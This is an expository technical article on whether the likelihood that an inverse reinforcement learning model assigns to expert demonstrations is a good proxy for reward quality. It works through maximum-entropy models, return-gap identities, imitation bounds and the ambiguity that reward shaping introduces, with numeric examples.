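# The likelihood of demonstrations as a proxy for reward

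## What it means for a reward model to make a demonstration likely

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. It is useful when a goal is hard to specify but easy to demonstrate. A formula for good driving, for example, is hard to get right, but recordings of competent drivers are easy to collect. An IRL algorithm uses the recordings to fit a reward model, which is a function that assigns a number to each state, action or trajectory and stands in for the drivers' actual goal. Many algorithms choose the function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, and researchers often use that same probability to judge the result. Whether a high probability means a good reward depends a lot on what is being compared.

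### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state (such as a taxi's position on the road network) and takes an action (such as a left turn). It then moves to a new state, which can depend on chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

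Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations, which are an expert's trajectories, to search for a reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for a policy. Each trajectory therefore has two returns, a true return under the reward function the expert cared about and a learned return under the reward model.

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a reward that is the same for every state and action is a valid solution, since it makes all behaviour equally optimal. Real experts also make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour may find no sensible reward. An algorithm needs some assumption about how the expert's choices depend on reward so that it can calculate how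 probable a demonstration is under a given reward function.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the assumption that most later work has kept. They described each trajectory by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, and required the model's average feature counts to equal those in the demonstrations. Many probability distributions meet that requirement. They took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the requirement itself. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, it has a simple form:

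p(trajectory) = exp(learned return) / Z

or, in natural logarithms,

log p(trajectory) = learned return − log Z.

Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(learned return) over every trajectory the agent could have taken. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The trajectory with the highest return is the most likely one, but the expert can still make mistakes, which are less likely the more return they lose.

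The algorithm fits the reward by adjusting the feature weights to raise the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrations' feature counts minus the model's expected counts, so the fitting ends when the two match. The model and the expert then earn the same return under any reward that is linear in those features. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still teaches the method in this form, and *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) uses the same objective to derive several IRL methods that look quite different from each other.

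A step-by-step version, called maximum causal entropy, applies to worlds in which chance plays a part. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The "soft" value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. The soft value V of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. Both are computed backwards from the last step. The agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V), which is proportional to exp(Q). When the world is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the step probabilities multiply to exactly exp(return)/Z, where log Z is the soft value of the starting state.

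That agreement fails when transitions are random. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long, sure path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. Simply inserting the transition probabilities into the trajectory formula in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the formula predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the sure path always has the higher expected return.

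*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, as the first likelihood-based IRL method in which the agent chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value. Bayesian IRL uses a "hard" value, which assumes perfect behaviour from the next step onwards. With this value, the highest-reward behaviour may not be the most probable. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally good routes between two points, where one route separates from the others at the start and the remaining two share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the hard-value model gives the lone route 50% and the other two 25% each, because it splits the probability evenly at each junction. A more likely demonstration therefore has a higher learned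 return exactly under the maximum-entropy model in a deterministic world, but one cannot assume this for every likelihood in the IRL literature.

### Comparing trajectories and comparing models

Someone who asks whether likelihood tracks reward may have either of two questions in mind:

- Within one model, do the trajectories it scores as more likely earn more true reward?
- Across models, does the one that makes the demonstrations more likely have the better reward function, or produce the better policy?

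Within one model, Z is constant, so it cancels when one trajectory's log-probability is subtracted from another's, leaving the difference between their learned returns. Ranking trajectories by likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by learned return, and the only open question is how closely learned return follows true return. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) rely on this step in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, where they treat Z as constant and describe the log-probability as proportional to the return. Strictly, the log-probability is the return minus a constant, but the constant doesn't affect correlations.

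Z depends on the set of possible trajectories as well as on the model. In the taxi data that Ziebart and colleagues used, each trip had its own destination and so its own set of possible routes. A trip across town, with thousands of alternative routes, can have a far lower probability than a trip round the corner, even if both drivers chose perfectly.

Z differs between reward models. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is their average learned return minus log Z, so a new reward function raises it only if it raises the demonstrations' returns relative to those of the other trajectories the expert could have taken. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory also adds 5 to log Z and leaves the likelihood unchanged. Reward shaping, which adds differences of a state function to the step rewards, is a subtler change of this kind. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under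 Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) splits the log-likelihood into terms for the expert's actions and terms for the world's transitions. With known dynamics, only the action terms depend on the reward, so the world's randomness does not affect the comparison between reward models.

### An example with three trajectories

Suppose an expert has three possible trajectories, A, B and C, with true returns 2, 1 and 0. In ten demonstrations, the expert takes A six times, B three times and C once, so the mean true return is 1.5. The normalizing constant Z, the sum of the exponentiated returns, is e² + e + 1, or about 11.11. Its log is about 2.408, so the true reward gives the demonstrations a mean log-likelihood of 1.5 − 2.408 = −0.908.

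That number is hard to interpret without knowing the highest value possible. An expert whose choices vary cannot be predicted perfectly, so no model's expected log-likelihood can exceed minus the entropy of the expert's behaviour. If this expert's choices follow the 6, 3, 1 split exactly, that maximum is about −0.898. The model falls short of it by about 0.010, which is the KL divergence from the expert's behaviour to the model. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected log-likelihood, as *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out.

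The table compares the true reward with three other models on the same ten demonstrations.

| Reward model | Learned returns of A, B, C | Mean learned return of the demonstrations | log Z | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.408 | −0.908 |
| True reward, tripled | 6, 3, 0 | 4.5 | 6.051 | −1.551 |
| Zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 |
| Closest fit | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 1.405 | 2.303 | −0.898 |

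Tripling every reward does not change the ranking of A, B and C, so a policy that maximises the tripled reward is exactly as good as before. The learned return of the demonstrations also triples, but their average log-likelihood falls from −0.908 to −1.551. Under the tripled reward, A has a probability of 95%, whereas the expert took it only 60% of the time. The six demonstrations of A become somewhat more likely, but the four of B and C become so much less likely that the average drops.

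The row of zeros shows a more serious problem with selecting models by likelihood. A reward of zero everywhere ranks no trajectory above another, so it is useless for training a policy. Yet it gets a higher likelihood than the tripled reward, which ranks every trajectory correctly.

In this model, the size of the rewards also determines how reliably the expert is assumed to choose well. Other formulations use a separate parameter for that reliability. Ratia and colleagues divide the action values by a "temperature", where a high temperature means near-random choice. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) multiplies them by a constant c, which represents confidence in the demonstrator. Tripling all the rewards has the same effect as tripling c. A poor log-likelihood can therefore come from ranking trajectories wrongly or from ranking them correctly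 with the wrong confidence, and you can't tell which from the log-likelihood alone.

The closest fit in the table is not the true reward either. A model with returns of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 reproduces the 6, 3, 1 split and reaches the ceiling, whereas the true reward implies probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. With ten demonstrations, this difference is just sampling noise. If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model under the true reward, the true reward is expected to score higher on fresh demonstrations, at about −0.832 compared with −0.842 for the closest fit. Researchers therefore prefer to compare models by held-out likelihood, which is measured on demonstrations not used in fitting.

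### A density fitted to the expert's states

Some researchers compute the probability of a trajectory without a reward model. They fit a density to the states the expert visited, which is a smooth curve that is high where the expert often went and low elsewhere. Baimukashev and colleagues do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each recorded state and adds the bumps. They estimate how often each state and each pair of consecutive states occurs, then combine the two estimates into a log-probability for the whole trajectory.

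Confusingly, both kinds of probability appear in the same method. Baimukashev and colleagues want to choose features for the reward but have no true rewards to check against. They use the fitted density as a stand-in label, keep the features that correlate best with it, and then fit the feature weights by maximum-entropy IRL. The justification is the formula log p = return − log Z, but that formula applies to a probability derived from a reward, not to a density obtained by counting visited states.

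The density of demonstrations at a state can be high whether or not the expert likes that state. Suppose every possible route crosses a doorway once. The density there is high because every demonstration passes through it. In the maximum-entropy model, however, any reward for the doorway raises the return of every route equally, and the normalizer Z cancels the increase, so the demonstrations carry no information about whether the expert likes the doorway. Inferring preference requires accounting for where the expert could have gone instead, which a reward model's likelihood does and a density does not.

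### Why likelihood serves as a score

The simplest reason to use the likelihood of demonstrations as a proxy is that the true reward is usually unknown. If researchers knew it, they could train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return, but they would hardly need IRL. Brown and colleagues wrote that, until shortly before their work, there were no practical methods for estimating how well a policy learned from demonstrations performs when the true reward is unknown. Theoretical bounds existed but were too loose to use. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward learning as maximising the log-likelihood of demonstrated actions, and the fraudsters' true reward function is not available to check the result against.

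The 2008 taxi study already used likelihood to score models of route choice. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The maximum-entropy model reached an average log-probability of −6.85 per path, against −7.91 for the hard-value action model, so a typical path is about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. The table's caption describes these paths as withheld, but the text refers to the training set, so it is unclear whether the figures are held-out likelihoods. The gap looks much smaller when measured by route overlap. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.30% for the action model.

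One can always compute or at least estimate a likelihood from a probabilistic model, but the normalizing constant Z is the hard part to calculate. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z in large or continuous domains as the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL. A common workaround is to sum over a short list of alternatives. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a limited number of feasible trajectories for each situation, and Ziebart and colleagues restricted their sum to a class of reasonably good routes.

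The score depends on which trajectories are listed. If we add to the example a fourth trajectory, D, with a return of 2, which the expert could have taken but never did, the true reward and the ten demonstrations stay the same. But log Z rises to 2.918 and the mean log-likelihood falls from −0.908 to −1.418, so an analyst who left D off the list would report a higher score.

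## What a high likelihood guarantees

The theoretical case for trusting likelihood rests on an exact identity that relates the likelihood of the demonstrations to return under the learned reward, and a family of bounds that relate it to return under the true reward. Guaranteeing a good policy requires the bounds, which are often too loose to use.

### Likelihood, return and luck

In the maximum causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action is Q − V, its soft value minus that of the state. Written out, this is

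log p(action) = reward + expected V(next state) − V(current state).

If later rewards count for less, a discount factor γ multiplies the expected V. For simplicity, suppose there is no discounting. When these log-probabilities are summed over a whole trajectory, the V of each state after the first appears with a plus sign in the step before the agent reaches it and with a minus sign when the agent acts from it. In a deterministic world the expected next state is the actual one, so these terms cancel, leaving the learned return minus the V of the starting state. This is the formula log p = return − log Z again, with V(start) as log Z.

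In a random world the cancellation leaves a remainder:

sum of action log-probabilities = learned return − V(start) − luck.

Luck here means the sum, over all steps, of the V of the state the agent reached minus the V it could expect before the move. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 4 or 0 with equal chance. The soft values of the two actions are 1 and 2, and V(start) is log(e + e²), or about 2.313.

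| Trajectory | Learned return | Luck | Log-probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 1 | 0 | −1.313 |
| Gamble, won | 4 | +2 | −0.313 |
| Gamble, lost | 0 | −2 | −0.313 |

The lost gamble has the lowest return of the three, yet its action is more probable than the sure option because gambling was the better decision. An action's log-probability does not depend on whether the gamble wins or loses. When returns depend heavily on chance, ranking trajectories by likelihood can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by return, even if the reward model is perfect.

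Varied starting states cause a similar problem, as in the taxi trips, because V(start) differs between them. Adding V(start) from the fitted model back to the log-probability solves this. Adding the luck back is harder because it requires the transition probabilities.

### The return-gap identity

Luck averages to zero over many trajectories, no matter who chooses the actions, as long as V was computed with the real transition probabilities. Averaging over the expert's trajectories therefore leaves only the expert's learned return minus V(start).

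The soft policy is the one that maximises learned return plus entropy, where entropy measures how random its choices are. V(start) is the maximum it reaches. Substituting that in gives

expected log-likelihood = expert's learned return − (model's learned return + model's entropy),

where the "model's" return and entropy are those of the policy that the reward model itself implies. With discounting, the identity still holds if every sum gives step t the weight γ^t.

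In 2022, Zeng, Li and colleagues built an IRL algorithm on this discounted log-likelihood and derived the likelihood's gradient in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* writes out the identity in full and credits it to them. It describes maximising likelihood as minimising the "expected return gap" between the expert and the model.

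The example with trajectories A, B and C illustrates the identity. Under the true reward, the expert's mean return is 1.5. The model's own policy has a mean return of 1.575 and an entropy of 0.832, and 1.5 − 1.575 − 0.832 is about −0.908, the log-likelihood from the earlier table. Adding the expert's entropy of 0.898 to its mean return gives 2.398, compared with 2.408 for the model. The difference of 0.010 is the KL divergence. The KL divergence is therefore the amount by which the expert's return plus entropy falls short of the highest achievable total, with returns scored by the reward model.

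Both returns in the identity are learned returns, so closing the gap between them need not close the gap in true return. The example specifies the true reward, so the next table also gives the true return of each model's own policy. The expert's mean true return is 1.5.

| Reward model | Mean log-likelihood | Expert's learned return | Own policy's learned return | Own policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
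| True reward | −0.908 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 1.575 |
| True reward, tripled | −1.551 | 4.5 | 5.844 | 1.948 |
| Zero everywhere | −1.099 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Closest fit | −0.898 | 1.405 | 1.405 | 1.5 |

The zero reward has no gap in learned return because every policy earns nothing under it, but its policy chooses at random and earns half a point less true reward than the expert. The tripled reward has the largest gap in learned return and the worst likelihood, yet its policy earns the most true reward. Its likelihood is poor because its policy behaves differently from the expert, and in this case the different behavior earns more than the expert's.

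With linear rewards, the gap between the two learned returns is even less informative. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximising likelihood is the dual of the maximum-entropy problem that Ziebart and colleagues posed in 2008. The likelihood is then concave in the weights, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. At that maximum, the model's average features match those of the demonstrations, so the two learned returns are equal and the log-likelihood equals minus the entropy of the model's policy. This is true whether the features are good or bad. A route model whose only feature is distance will match the drivers' average distance and show a gap of zero, even if the drivers were avoiding tolls.

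### Algorithms that maximise likelihood

The identity also gives several IRL methods a common description. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* argues that four of them all maximise the likelihood of expert behaviour, explicitly or implicitly:

- ML-IRL, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, does so directly. It alternates one step of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward.
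- Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL) assigns a reward of 1 to demonstrated behaviour and 0 to everything else, then learns soft Q-values.
- Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn) learns the soft Q-values without a separate reward model and recovers the reward as the difference between Q and the expected V of the next state.
- f-IRL adjusts a reward that depends only on the state until the model visits states about as often as the expert does.

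For SQIL and IQ-Learn the match is approximate, because their objectives add regularisation terms to the likelihood. The proof for f-IRL looks unsound. It starts from a gradient that is a covariance between trajectories, which measures whether trajectories with more reward also pass through states that the expert visits more often than the model does. The proof then equates the average covariance within trajectories with the covariance over all visited states. These differ by the covariance between trajectories, which is the quantity the proof is meant to calculate. A weaker claim still holds, which is that if the model visits every state as often as the expert does, the gradient of the likelihood is also zero. This is because, for a state-only reward, that gradient depends only on the difference in visits.

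These methods share an objective but do not recover equally good rewards. Zeng and colleagues argue that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers transfer poorly to new environments, because its Q-values depend on the original environment's dynamics and do not strictly satisfy the equation that links Q to V.

For ML-IRL with a general differentiable reward, Zeng and colleagues show that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of iterations. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where the likelihood stops improving, which may not be the best one. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to rewards represented by very wide two-layer neural networks and prove convergence to a global optimum of the likelihood. The number of steps needed to get within ε of that optimum grows as ε to the power of −8, so halving the error can multiply the number of steps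 by 256.

Neither result rules out a step that lowers the likelihood. *Trust Region Reward Optimization* aims to prevent such steps. It approximates the return gap by comparing the expert with the old policy, which avoids computing the policy that a new reward would produce. Its central theorem is that the log-likelihood under the new reward is at least this approximation minus C × ε, where ε is now the largest change in reward for any state-action pair. The algorithm picks the reward that maximises this lower bound. The old reward is always among the options and has ε = 0, so the likelihood cannot fall. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and an exact solution for the optimal policy at every round.

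The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because C seems to be large enough to stop the algorithm from ever changing the reward. Changing every reward by at most ε changes a discounted return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The approximation is a difference between two returns, so it can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But C is at least 2/(1 − γ)² times the number of actions, which is always larger than 2/(1 − γ). The penalty therefore exceeds every possible gain, and the best choice is always to keep the old reward. On CartPole, a small balancing task, the paper takes γ = 0.9 and calculates C as about 111,374, while the possible gain is at most 20 per unit of ε. The paper mentions in a footnote that the search can stall at the old reward, a known limitation of this family of algorithms, but the arithmetic implies that the exact version stalls every time.

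The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), uses a much smaller, adaptive penalty and approximate policies. The theorem does not cover it, so its strong benchmark returns are purely experimental evidence.

### From likelihood to true return

If the model's policy is close to the expert's, the two policies earn similar amounts under any bounded reward. This includes the true reward, the one the expert cared about, even if nobody knows what it is.

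Suppose that the true reward at each step lies between 0 and Rmax. Suppose also that the expert and the model act side by side from the same starting state with the same chance events, and choose the same action as often as their probabilities allow. The probability that they choose differently in a given state is then the total variation distance between their action distributions, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. The average probability of disagreement over the states the expert visits, with later states given less weight, is therefore also at most √(KL/2), where KL here is the average divergence per step.

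Up to the first disagreement, the expert and the model earn the same rewards. Afterwards the model might earn nothing while the expert earns Rmax at every step, or the reverse. A disagreement at step t costs at most γ^t × Rmax/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted probabilities of a disagreement over all steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so

difference in true return ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ)² × √(KL/2).

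*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states this bound for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions without a reward model. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a bound twice as large for rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. However, that bound uses the KL divergence from the model to the expert, while a high likelihood controls only the divergence from the expert to the model.

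With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the bound is useful only when the KL divergence is very small. No policy can earn more than 100, but a divergence of 0.02 per step gives a bound of 10,000 × 0.1 = 1000, ten times the largest possible difference. Lowering the bound to 10 requires a divergence of 0.000002. The bound depends on the square root of the divergence, so making it ten times tighter requires a divergence one hundred times smaller.

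The KL divergence is also hard to determine, because it is the gap between the log-likelihood and its maximum, which depends on the unknown entropy of the expert's behaviour. Comparing two models on the same demonstrations shows which is closer to the expert, but not how far away the better one is. However, if the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the set of actions is discrete, the maximum is zero and the KL divergence is minus the log-likelihood.

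The derivation doesn't use the learned reward either, so the same guarantee holds for a policy cloned without a reward model if it has the same KL divergence. A high likelihood thus guarantees something about the model's own policy in the environment where the expert acted, but not about the reward function, even though people usually turn to IRL because they want a reward function they can use elsewhere.

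### How much tighter the bounds can get

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) constructs an example in which behavioural cloning does as badly as a bound with the factor 1/(1 − γ)² allows, up to a constant factor, and concludes that the quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. An expert walking a tightrope, for instance, might earn 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100 when γ = 0.99. A model that makes the wrong move with probability 0.001 at each step, and earns nothing after falling, has an expected discounted return of about 90.9. Multiplying the disagreement probability, 0.001, by 1/(1 − γ)² = 10,000 gives a bound of 10, close to the actual loss of 9.1.

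In the same example, the KL divergence per step is about 0.001, which gives a far worse bound of 224. All the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is unnecessary for this expert. If the expert always takes one particular action, the probability that the model takes another is at most the negative log-probability it assigns to the expert's action. This quantity is the KL divergence, without a square root, so the bound returns to 10.

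Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this advantage of the log-likelihood into general theorems. They consider trajectories of H steps whose total reward lies between 0 and R, and compare the expert and the model by the squared Hellinger distance. To compute it, take the square root of each trajectory's probability under both policies, square the difference, and add up the results over all trajectories. It never exceeds the KL divergence between the two distributions. For a deterministic expert they prove that

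expert's true return − model's true return ≤ 4R × squared Hellinger distance.

The number of steps does not appear separately in the bound. The proof uses the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the trajectory, and counts a loss of at most R if it does. That probability is the same whether one follows the expert's states or the model's, so the proof avoids the usual difficulty that a model's mistakes take it into states where nobody has measured its accuracy.

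The theorem is useful in practice because maximising likelihood makes the Hellinger distance small. With n demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, Foster and colleagues bound the shortfall by 8R × log(2N/δ)/n, where R is the maximum return, N is the number of candidates and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million candidates, a failure probability of 5%, a maximum return of 100 and a thousand demonstrations, the policy with the highest likelihood falls at most 14 points short of the expert. This bound is the same for trajectories of 50 steps or 5000, as long as the maximum return and the set of candidates stay the same. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow as trajectories got longer.

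Experts who vary their choices are harder to imitate. For them, the bound has an additional term, √(6σ² × squared Hellinger distance), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected return. The value of σ² is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most R²/4. With R = 100 and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01, the bound for a deterministic expert is 4 points. The additional term is about 2.4 points if σ is 10, and about 12.2 points if σ is 50, its maximum here. Foster and colleagues show that this dependence on the variance cannot be improved in general, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. The maximum-entropy model assumes a random expert, so the weaker bound usually applies to IRL.

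The assumption that the candidates include the expert's policy is also demanding in IRL, because some reward function in the chosen family, combined with the assumed way of choosing actions, would have to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Human drivers with habits, limited foresight or goals outside the feature list won't meet this requirement. Foster and colleagues give some guarantees for the misspecified case but leave a thorough study to others. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case and finds that when no candidate matches the expert, errors after log-likelihood training do grow with the length of the sequence. It also describes a trivial failure that can occur when candidates can give actions a probability close to zero. A policy that copies the expert nearly perfectly but gives one demonstrated action a probability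 of zero has a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so a much worse policy can score higher.

### A model that is 99% noise

Average log-likelihood can also conceal bad behaviour when trajectories are long. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes van den Oord and Dambre's argument about image-generating models. If an excellent model is mixed with white noise so that 99% of the generated images are noise, the mixture still gives every real image at least one hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gave it. Its log-likelihood therefore falls by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, while good models of even small images can differ by thousands of nats.

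The same arithmetic applies to trajectories. Suppose that before each run, a policy commits to either imitating the expert perfectly, with probability 1%, or acting at random throughout, with probability 99%. On 1000-step demonstrations, its log-likelihood is less than 0.005 nats per step below that of a perfect imitator, but its expected true return is almost that of random behaviour.

On recorded demonstrations, this policy predicts very well after a brief start. Suppose there are four actions and the expert is deterministic. Before the first step, the mixture gives expert behaviour a weight of 1%. Random behaviour would match five expert actions in a row with probability 1/1024, so after five such actions the weight is 91%. From then on, the mixture predicts almost like the expert. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about images, where a mixture that generates mostly noise can still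 fill in missing pixels or classify pictures accurately. A test on recorded data therefore measures how well the model recognises good behaviour, while its return depends on what it does when it has to choose the first five actions itself.

The bounds of Foster and colleagues are consistent with this example, since they use the divergence over the whole trajectory. A total loss of 4.61 nats makes the bounds useless, even though it averages only 0.00461 nats per step over 1000 steps. A per-step log-likelihood should therefore always be reported with the length of the trajectories.

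IRL models may be less exposed, because the mixture's actions depend on the result of an earlier coin toss, whereas an ordinary reward model implies a policy that depends only on the current state. Such a policy can't reproduce the mixture exactly unless the state includes the history, as it does for a language model, whose state is all the text so far.

The bounds cover only the soft policy that the reward model implies, so a new policy trained on the learned reward can also fail. Suppose an expert chooses evenly among a million equally good routes and never takes a disastrous one, D. A reward model gives the million routes the same learned return but gives D 2.3 points more, which makes D ten times as probable as any other single route. The model's own policy takes D about once in 100,000 runs, and its KL divergence from the expert is only 0.00001. An optimiser that maximises learned return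 will choose D every time.

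## How a wrong reward can fit as well as the right one

In the example with a million routes, the reward model was slightly wrong about the expert's behaviour, so its likelihood was slightly below the ceiling. But a wrong reward can also have the same likelihood as the true one, because different reward functions can imply exactly the same behaviour. It can even have a higher likelihood if the expert doesn't choose in the way the model assumes.

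### One policy, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a maximum-entropy expert perfectly. They assume that the analyst knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as if after watching the expert forever. Their theorem rearranges the formula for the log-probability of an action:

reward = log p(action) + v(current state) − γ × expected v(next state).

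Here p is the expert's policy, which must give every action a nonzero probability, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. For every choice of v, the formula gives a reward whose soft policy is exactly the expert's. Adding γ × expected v(next state) to this reward gives Q = log p(action) + v(current state). Because the probabilities add up to one, the sum of exp(Q) over the actions is exp(v). So v is the soft value of the state, and the soft policy, exp(Q − v), equals p.

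All of these rewards reach the highest possible likelihood, and there are many of them. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy has only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining 100 numbers are the values of v, and the demonstrations contain no information about them.

In the extreme case where v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the expert takes it. This reward has the highest possible likelihood but contains no information beyond those frequencies.

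### Shaping in a three-step corridor

Any two rewards in this family differ by reward shaping. In one example, an agent walks along a corridor with three positions: start, middle and last. At each position it can walk forward or leave through a side door, which ends the run. Walking forward from the last position leads to the exit and earns 1. Every other action earns 0. There is no discounting.

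Shaping gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. Let the potentials be 0, 1 and 2 at the three positions, and 0 at the exit and outside the side doors.

| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Middle to last | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Last to exit | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Full walk | 1 | 0 | 1 |

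The shaped rewards for the three side doors are 0, −1 and −2, so an agent that leaves early still has a return of 0. The four possible trajectories therefore have the same returns under both rewards. In both cases, Z is e + 3, or about 5.72, and the full walk has a probability of 47.5% and a log-probability of −0.744.

However, over the three steps of the full walk, the correlation between the true and shaped rewards is −1, because the shaped reward penalises only the one step that earns true reward. An analyst who compared the two rewards step by step would conclude that the model had learned the opposite of the goal, even though the rewards agree perfectly over complete trajectories. The shaped reward also ranks an unfinished walk above a finished one if the recording stops after two steps, when the shaped return is 2 and the true return is 0.

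### When the difference matters

Shaping is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where the expert acted. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines two earlier results to show this. The first is that a maximum-entropy expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and "redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The second is that neither changes how a reward ranks policies by expected return. So if the expert follows the assumed model and the data are unlimited, any reward with the maximum likelihood ranks every policy correctly. This is stronger than the bounds on true return, which cover only the model's own policy, but it requires a perfect fit and a correct model of the expert.

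A reward model that has learned a shaped reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose builders alter the corridor so that walking forward from the middle leads back to the start, while the middle side door leads to the last position. Under the true reward, the best plan is to walk forward, take the side door and walk forward again, for a return of 1. But suppose the model has stored the shaped reward for each position and action. It gives 1 for walking forward from the start or the middle, and −1 for taking the middle side door or walking forward from the last position. The best plan under the model is to keep walking between the start and the middle. After 100 steps, the learned return is 100 and the true return is 0.

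A reward model that also takes the next state as input can still have this problem. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment if it uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. In the altered corridor, this shaping would give a reward of −1 for the step from the middle back to the start, so the rewards around the circle would sum to zero. But the original demonstrations contain no such step, so the model could give it any reward without affecting the likelihood. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the standard models of choice can guarantee the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor change, though changing only the starting state does no harm.

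*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* argues that methods that learn a reward function directly, unlike IQ-Learn, avoid the problem. This seems too optimistic, because a directly learned reward can be any member of the family that Cao and colleagues describe, and every member gives the demonstrations the same likelihood. If such methods do transfer better, the reason must be the form of the reward model or the way it is trained.

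The ambiguity also matters when people use the inferred reward to explain behaviour, as researchers do when they apply IRL to animals. If an animal ran through the corridor, the shaped reward would suggest that it liked corridors and disliked the exit, even though the true reward had nothing to do with corridors.

### Ways to narrow down the reward

One remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. An expert with the same goal in the altered corridor would usually not walk in circles, so the two sets of demonstrations together rule out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ sufficiently. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknowns, the 100 soft values in each environment. But if the environments are nearly the same,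 the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

The leftover constant is harmless only when all runs have the same length. In the corridor, adding 1 to the reward at every step would add 3 to the total for the full walk but only 1 to the total for leaving at once.

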